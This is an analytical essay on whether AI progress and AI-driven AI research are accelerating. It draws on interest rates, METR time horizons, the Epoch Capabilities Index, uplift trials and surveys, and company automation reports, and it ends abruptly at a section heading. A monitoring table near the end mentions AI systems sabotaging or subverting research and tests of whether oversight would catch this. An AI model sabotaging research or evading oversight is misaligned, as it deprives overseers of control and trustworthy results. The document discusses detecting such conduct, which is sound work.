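
Output statistics describe the past, whereas long-term interest rates reflect expectations. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the standard model,

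real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction,

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With θ = 1, impatience of 1% and no risk of extinction, expected growth of 30% a year implies an interest rate of 31%. As *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out, the argument applies even to US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

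In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. The argument supports the first possibility over the second only if markets are well informed.

It is also less sensitive to small probabilities than the 31% suggests. Suppose a bond becomes worthless to its owner if transformative AI arrives before the bond matures, because the owner is either dead or too rich to need the money, and is unaffected otherwise. If p is the probability that transformative AI arrives within T years, the bond's yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

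| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield (points) | Rise in 30-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

A 50% chance of a singularity within ten years would raise interest rates enough to be easy to detect. A 25% chance within thirty years would raise them by only one percentage point, and government borrowing or a change in people's saving could have the same effect.

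Economists also disagree about how strongly interest rates would react and in which direction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will redirect wages to whoever controls it, in proportion to their wealth when it arrives. Households then compete to build wealth before that date, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Nordhaus wrote that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This conflicts with his own equation, in which each unit of capital produces ever more output and should therefore earn a rising return.

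Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. In one of Trammell's examples, AI keeps creating new things that people badly want, so an extra dollar may still be valuable to them when they are rich. They would then have a reason to save, and rates might rise much less. In another, people who fear extinction may also keep saving, since money is useful only in the futures they survive.

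The Stanford tracker uses the real yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds. The June 2026 version rated it as neutral and the July update raised this to mild evidence, though both described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. Such rates seem hard to reconcile with investors giving even odds to transformative AI by 2036, at least under the standard model, but they are compatible with smaller probabilities. The AI boom could also raise rates even if investors don't expect transformative AI, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings.

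## Whether AI capability measures can show acceleration

Economic statistics reflect AI only after companies use it. Tests of AI systems measure ability more directly, and new results arrive with every major release. But ability has no natural unit, so whether it seems to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it.

### The choice of scale

Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating of players' strength. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points of difference between two players multiplies the odds that the stronger one wins by ten. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.26 every year. As Ord points out, this progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and since both scales are natural, it is unclear which describes it better.

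Taking the logarithm of a measure can likewise make super-exponential growth disappear, but it doesn't change the date at which the measure becomes infinite. Ord extends the point about dates to any two measures he calls "similar", meaning each grows without bound whenever the other does.

The average time between failures becomes infinite when the share of correct answers reaches 100%, so the two measures are not similar in this sense. Ord notes that the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, is somewhat like the average time between failures.

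### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined each task's length as the average time of those who succeeded. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times.

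Longer tasks are usually harder for AI systems too. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its success rate p on tasks of length t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant β determines how steeply the chance of success falls with task length. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, not in how long the AI system takes or can run unattended. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days.

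A single system's time horizon is much less certain than the trend across systems. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. If the task suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every system's measured horizon will be too long, but such shared errors have little effect on the slope of the trend.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) contrasts the time horizon with a bounded measure, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length. The table compares the two for one-hour tasks, using METR's finding that a system's horizon at 80% success is about a fifth of its horizon at 50%.

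| 50% time horizon (hours) | Success rate on one-hour tasks | Odds of success | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 77% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 86% | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 92% | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 95% | 19.8 | 3.0 |

If the horizon doubles at a constant pace, the success rate rises more and more slowly, while the logarithm of the odds of success rises at a constant rate, as Elo ratings do in chess.

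If the horizon became infinite, the success rate would be 100% on tasks of every length. Kwa and colleagues mention that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon. Ord adds that such a system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the benchmark, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. He also doubts that a longer horizon would by itself shorten the generation time, because the horizon measures duration, not speed. A hyperbola fitted to time horizons could therefore correctly predict when the horizon becomes infinite without predicting an intelligence explosion.

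### Hyperbola, faster exponential or break

The doubling time depends strongly on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with more tasks, gives shorter doubling times for more recent starting years.

| Series | Period | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 196 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 |
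| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes 95% intervals of 162–223 days for the full period of the update and 107–161 days for the period since 2023. The intervals do not overlap, which suggests that growth sped up. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 was too far above the long-run trend to be likely by chance (p = 0.006).

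Both hyperbolic growth and a single change of pace would produce shorter doubling times for later starting years. Suppose the horizon doubled every 207 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days in 2024 and 2025. The three years from 2023 would then contain 1.8 doublings in the first year and 8.2 in the next two, an average of one every 110 days. The doubling time would appear to fall from 207 to 110 to 89 days as the starting year moved later, even though the pace had changed only once.

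Comparing doubling times across separate periods after 2024 would be a better test. After a break the doubling time stays at its new value, whereas on a hyperbola it keeps falling in proportion to the time left before t*. But Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, which they gave as the reason for their low confidence in the trend for those years.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data: an exponential, one that accelerated steadily, one that could bend either way and one that levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. The accelerating curve would probably reach a horizon of 125 years of human work between mid-2028 and early 2032, and the exponential between mid-2031 and late 2033. The curve that levelled off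 almost never reached even one month.

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. The Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible dates for the singularity, which hardly narrowed when the data were added, so the data contained no useful information about the date. After adding older models, Moss saw a kink that a single smooth trend fit poorly, but did not test a curve with a break.

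*Think Fast* (2026) compares exponential and hyperbolic fits on a different set of tests, in which models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. The exponential fit slightly better, explaining 87% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with 82% for the hyperbola. The hyperbola's bigger problem was that its blow-up date moved a great deal when the researchers refitted it to randomly resampled data, while the exponential remained stable.

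There is therefore good evidence that growth has been faster since about 2024. A single switch from one exponential to a faster one is enough to explain the data, though a hyperbola is also possible.

The measured pace also depends on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They attribute much of the gap to the SWE-bench time estimates, which were too short for the easiest problems. This made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep. METR reports that tasks that involve operating a computer by sight had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than software tasks. At one doubling every 131 days, such a gap would take about two years to close, so a single date could not apply to both kinds of work.

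### Where the task suite ends

By 2026 the best systems had come close to the limits of METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A statistician who works with METR commented under Moss's post that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. METR relies on estimated times for the others.

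Because there are so few long tasks, the results depend on details of the analysis. METR tried several alternative analyses for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon in March 2026.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
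| Correction for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0–60% possible |

Oddly, better performance on short tasks produced a shorter horizon. The curve has only two adjustable constants, so a few failures on trivial tasks force it to slope gently throughout. Without those failures, it can fall more steeply and cross 50% sooner. Leaving out the public tasks shortened the horizon mainly by removing five machine-learning tasks at which this model excelled. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The resulting drop from 12 to 7.2 hours corresponds to about three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

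Some of these errors make growth look faster than it is. The longest estimated task lengths in any noisy list are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems most. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had understated the horizons of weak systems and overstated those of strong ones. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. If a two-year series doubles every 89 days, cutting its final value by 20% raises the average doubling time to only about 93 days, so the mistake cannot explain the speed-up since 2024. It could matter more to someone looking for a change within the last few months.

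*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that METR excludes systems with 50% horizons above 16 hours when it fits its trend. A sudden jump in horizons past that limit would therefore not show up in the trend. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible horizon values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. METR's plot had ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

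Longer tasks would extend the range, but their difficulty might not rise with length in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They warn that another flat stretch could appear among tasks longer than a day. Horizons would then jump without any unusual gain in ability, which would look like an acceleration.

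Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly from its successes and failures. After rescaling, these estimates closely matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's plot may therefore be more reliable as a chart of relative ability, like Elo ratings, than as a measurement in hours. If so, ability has grown faster since 2024, and the flat stretch did not create the speed-up.

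### Joining benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the limits of a single set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Once every new model scores close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer show how fast models are improving.

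Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how the index joins old and new tests. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores. If some models took both an old benchmark and a newer one, and others took the newer one and a third, these overlaps allow all three to go on the same scale even if no model took them all.

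The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them with WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The published ECI uses the same method but numbers its scale differently. The calculation did not use release dates or computing power, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

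A straight-line rise in capability scores is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, because the two would be measuring the same progress in different units. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons well (R² = 0.85). By their formula, a rise of 0.55 units a year doubles the horizon about every four months. Both scales use the same S-shaped formula as Elo ratings.

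The ECI has a ceiling too, although Epoch AI can raise it by adding harder tests. On the index's scale, a rise from 97% to 99% on a benchmark is about the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 75%, but a few errors in the answer key can hide the rise from 97% to 99%. The difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate because hardly any model does well on them yet. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are.

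A single score also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. If developers focused more on skills the benchmarks cover, the index could accelerate without a broader improvement in AI.

### The break in 2024 and the years since

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at whichever date best fits the data, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. Kwa and colleagues had found that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold speed-up. The two studies mostly use different tests, so their agreement strengthens the case that progress sped up.

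The cause is less clear. Ho and colleagues link the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But the estimated break came several months before OpenAI introduced the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. An error of a few months in the estimated date could explain the gap.

Since the break, the pace has been roughly steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at about 15 ECI points a year, using data up to December 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data up to September 2026, finds 14 points a year since September 2024.

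This steadiness counts against an early singularity. On a logarithmic scale such as the ECI, hyperbolic growth adds points at a rate inversely proportional to the time left before t*. The table shows what the average annual gain would be between September 2024 and September 2026 if hyperbolic growth began at the April 2024 break and averaged 15 points a year until December 2025.

| Blow-up at the start of | Points a year, September 2024 to September 2026 |
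|---|---|
| 2028 | 19.4 |
| 2030 | 17.1 |
| 2035 | 15.9 |
| 2045 | 15.4 |
| Never (exponential) | 15.0 |

Ho and colleagues' trend estimate is uncertain by about plus or minus 20%. If Epoch AI's figure of 14 has a similar margin, it could be as high as 17. A blow-up in 2028 fits badly and one in 2030 is borderline, but the index cannot distinguish a blow-up in 2035 from no blow-up at all. If the ECI itself followed a hyperbola, rather than the logarithm of one, its rate of gain would rise even faster and the steady pace would be harder to explain.

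The calculation only rules out a hyperbola that was already under way in 2024. If AI systems had contributed little to AI research until recently, the feedback could still be too weak to affect a two-year average.

### How soon an acceleration would show

The theoretical test by Li and colleagues needed anywhere from a few improvements to more than a hundred, depending on their size. Ho and colleagues studied the more practical question of how soon they could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress with an index like theirs. They generated artificial benchmark scores for imaginary models whose capability rose at a constant rate up to a certain date and faster from then on, while benchmark difficulty rose at a constant rate throughout. They then fitted two straight lines to the scores of the leading models and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough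 relative to the first.

The method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Accelerations of four or eight times made little difference to the detection time, but noise mattered much more. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was also slower if only a quarter of the models sped up, as might happen if one company automated its research before its competitors.

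The method's speed came with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data without any acceleration, the method reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. If an observer initially thought there was a 10% chance that progress had doubled in speed, an alarm would raise this probability to only about 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

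The real break in April 2024 narrowly failed the test because its speed-up of 1.95 times was below the threshold of two. A lower threshold would have caught it but also produced more false alarms. The simulated acceleration was a sudden jump to a new constant pace, which is easier to detect than the gradual start of a hyperbola.

### Which measure could carry a date

None of these series can support a prediction of t*. Moss's attempt with METR's data did not move the date from its starting value, and the ECI is consistent with every date from the early 2030s onwards.

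Time horizons would suit a prediction about a finite threshold, such as a horizon of one working month, because people can understand the unit and check the result. Testing such a prediction would require tasks of that length with reliable human completion times, which METR's current suite cannot provide.

The ECI is the better candidate at present. A forecaster could predict, for example, that the best score will rise by at least 30 points, about twice the current pace, in some twelve-month period before the end of 2028. The forecaster would have to fix the benchmarks and the method of calculation in advance, since adding data can shift the whole scale. Requiring the faster pace to last a full year would reduce the risk of a false alarm.

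Even a correct prediction of this kind would not establish the cause, because companies can also speed up progress by buying more computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and additional computing power for the rest. To tell whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, researchers would also need to know how much of the research AI does and how much faster that research has become.

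## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI can do much of the work in AI research without making the research much faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports, from company figures, that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Researchers also choose questions, design experiments, wait for results and interpret them, so generating half the code with AI doesn't necessarily double the speed of Google's research.

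The feedback loop depends on uplift, the factor by which AI raises the speed or output of researchers or research organisations. Measuring uplift requires comparing research done with AI to the same research done without it, but only one of the two can be observed.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

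speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the affected part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 5 hours and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 55 hours and is about 1.8 times as fast.

| Share of original time that AI affects | Speed-up if that part is 2 times faster | If 10 times faster | If instant |
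|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Even instant coding would raise the speed-up in the example only from 1.8 to 2. Extending AI's help to other kinds of work would raise it much more.

The share p refers to the time before AI. In the example, coding now takes only 5 of 55 hours, or 9%. Using that figure as p would give a speed-up of 1.1 instead of 1.8.

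The law also assumes that the work stays the same and that its parts are done one after another. If researchers have to spend 10 extra hours checking the AI's code, the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5. If they can do other work while the AI is coding, it rises to 2. Research progress speeds up less than the researchers do, because experiments also need computing power.

### Speed and value

People with AI tools also choose different tasks, which makes uplift ambiguous. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value.

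Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours a day on experiments that AI cannot speed up. She now spends seven hours on them and one hour using AI to build a dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken eight hours to build by hand, and it wasn't worth that much time.

| Measure | Reasoning | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | The experiments go no faster | 1.0 |
| New tasks | The day's output would have taken 15 hours without AI | 1.9 |
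| Value | The dashboard is worth between one and eight hours of experiments | 1.0 to 1.9 |

For research progress, value is the relevant measure, but people who estimate how much time AI saves them will often give the second.

Even large time savings can have a modest effect on total output. In an example METR discusses, Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, which makes the task five times as fast. With a weight of 0.11 for the affected tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 1, total output rises by only about 17%. METR thinks this is probably still too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from the specific tasks people gave to Claude and may not apply to similar tasks.

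The same problem arises with code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a note on uplift at Anthropic, METR (2026) asks how much more research value someone creates by producing eight times as much code. METR treats code and all other work as two inputs, so the answer depends on how easily one can replace the other (their elasticity of substitution).

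If the two inputs have equal weight and other work does not change, an elasticity of 1 gives 2.8 times the value, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 1.8 times. If researchers can use the inputs only in fixed proportions, the extra code adds no value.

### Controlled trials

A randomised trial can estimate what would have happened without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task.

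The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When the developers could use AI, most worked with the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They defined the tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so they could not make AI look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
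|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80.

The slowdown may be specific to this setting. The projects had over a million lines of code on average and very high quality standards, and the developers already knew them well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. They do not claim that AI slows developers elsewhere or that later models would have the same effect.

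The developers' misjudgement is more relevant to today's evidence than the slowdown itself, because much of the later evidence on uplift consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them. In this trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

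METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

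Selection of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose AI cuts the time for a quarter of a developer's tasks by 90% and makes no difference to the others. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 22.5% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the other three-quarters of the tasks to the trial, the data will show no saving.

Some developers also did unrelated work while an AI agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. One developer did not finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

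METR suggests several ways to improve the design, so O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* goes too far in concluding that controlled measurement has become nearly impossible. Higher pay and shorter trials could persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could also assign the tasks, which would stop developers from withholding some, although assigned tasks may be less like ordinary work. Randomly choosing which developers can use AI, instead of which tasks they can use it for, would also make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but even fewer people might agree to take part.

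A different approach is to study what people add to AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, proposes experiments with teams of humans and AI systems. These could show how valuable human labour remains as new models appear, and would not require people to give up AI.

### Surveys and records of work

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. One question was about how much faster AI made their work, and three others were about the value of what they produced. In one of those three, participants estimated how many copies of themselves, without access to AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

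The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the three questions about value. Participants estimated their uplift in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

These answers are probably too high. The figure for March 2025 covers a time when METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, although the survey had different participants. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who find AI useful may have been more willing to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported less uplift than any other group.

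METR also looked closely at seven participants who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Records of finished work avoid self-assessment, but still require an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI analysed the contributions of 41 core developers to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change by hand, and Epoch AI added up each developer's hours for each day.

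| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Second of 2025 (partial) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Third of 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| First of 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Second of 2026 (partial) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so the rise in 2026 suggests that AI has started to help much more. But on three-quarters of the days, the work would still have taken less than 12 hours without AI.

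The estimates are also rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI assigned all the hours to days on which a developer had saved changes, so three days of work saved on the last day would appear to have been done in one. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the developers would have built less or built it differently.

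MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If AI research works in a similar way, the amount of code or the number of experiments will rise much faster than the number of useful discoveries.

### What AI companies report

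The companies that build the leading models have the best access to evidence about their own research, but much of what they publish is employees' opinions. According to O'Reilly, 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in late 2025 reported a productivity gain of 50%. By 2026, the self-reported gain had reached roughly fourfold, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Anthropic's published system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The later figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people.

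METR suspects that Anthropic's employees answer such questions by estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI. As in the dashboard example, this estimate would include work they would never have done by hand.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index's accuracy depends on how well they can judge who led a piece of work.

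Claude could lead 26% of the work and still speed up research only slightly. If that work took 26% of the total working time before Claude, and Claude now did it instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The total speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration.

The index will also become harder to interpret as it rises. It can double only once more before reaching its maximum of 100%, so its growth must slow down even if research keeps accelerating. Under the same assumptions as before, going from 26% to 52% would raise the speed of research from 1.35 to 2.1 times its original level, while going from 90% to 95% would raise it from 10 to 20 times that level.

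Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for automated research, which AI would meet by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A doubling in pace would not by itself prove that automation was the cause, because the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun rising almost twice as fast in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI based this assessment on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention.

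According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The growth is strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers use AI much more than before, but it does not measure how much faster they make discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

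*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a test by outside researchers, who gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show how an automation index that counts engineering and not the quality of the result could give a high score to work that adds nothing to progress.

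### What could be monitored

To fill some of these gaps, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Some track automation or the pace of progress, while others track whether people can still oversee the research. The last column of the table combines their account with what companies and outside researchers have published.

| Metric | Availability |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Public; companies commonly publish test results |
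| Comparison of AI, humans and mixed teams | Public, but with few studies |
| Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage by AI | Some related tests; companies need versions for their own systems |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Public; many companies run them |
| Computing power needed for a given performance | Outside estimates |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Partly public |
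| AI's role in major decisions | No data; companies first have to design surveys |
| Researchers' use of their time | No data; companies first need suitable software |
| Defects in AI-generated work | No systematic data; companies first need a way to track them |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Incomplete; some companies are building detection systems |
| Number and performance of researchers | Private, with outside estimates of staff numbers |
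| Use of computing power by activity | Private, apart from isolated figures and outside estimates |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Private; companies could calculate it from their accounts |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Private; companies would have to compile lists |

Cunningham and colleagues found outside estimates of staff growth and of the computing power used for experiments, but no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. This is an important gap because such data would show how much AI labour companies use, though not how productive it is.

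Several of the private metrics would be ambiguous even if companies published them. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on computers, AI may be replacing researchers, or the company may be training larger models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automation could raise the number of researchers as well as lower it, because people who handle the remaining work may become more valuable until AI can do everything. They recommend reading several metrics together. For example, if a company uses more computing power to run AI for its own staff but not for its customers, automation is a more likely explanation than business growth.

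The 14 metrics don't include generation time, which Ord's condition for a singularity depends on. A company could calculate generation time from the date its researchers first used a model and the date they first used a successor that the model had helped to build. No company appears to publish these dates.

Public launch dates are a poor measure of how long AI models take to develop, because a company may hold back a finished model for months or develop two models in parallel. A better measure would also need to record new models separately from changes to the software around them, because those changes take much less time.

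Most of the proposed metrics detect automation only after it has happened, and they may give little warning of the most important change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automating the last weak link, such as setting research direction, could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics.

This makes it difficult to choose a level at which to act. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. By Amdahl's law, automating half of the original work would at most double the speed of research, so this trigger could come well before an explosion. The early warning may help planners, but it would not justify predicting a particular date. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds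 on its own metrics that would trigger limits.

Companies might also exaggerate automation to advertise their products, or understate it for fear of regulation. Competitors could learn from detailed figures on computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Independent organisations could check the data or run the staff surveys. Sarma and colleagues think companies may need to agree on common standards, because each has little reason to go first.

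The most direct check on all these reports would be to measure the pace of progress itself. One of the 14 metrics measures how much less computing power AI needs each year to reach the same performance. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of this improvement for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. These correspond to 1.8 and 3.3 doublings a year, so the gap between the estimates is almost as large as the change that a twofold acceleration would produce. Estimates for recent years are especially uncertain because companies have published little about the computing power they have used for training since 2024. Companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing those figures.

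## Returns to research effort and the limits set by compute

The growth of training efficiency also goes into every estimate of r, the returns ratio that determines whether fully automated research speeds up or slows down. To estimate r, researchers divide the growth of software quality by the growth of the research effort behind it. If effort doubled twice while quality doubled three times, r is about 1.5.

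### What past effort bought

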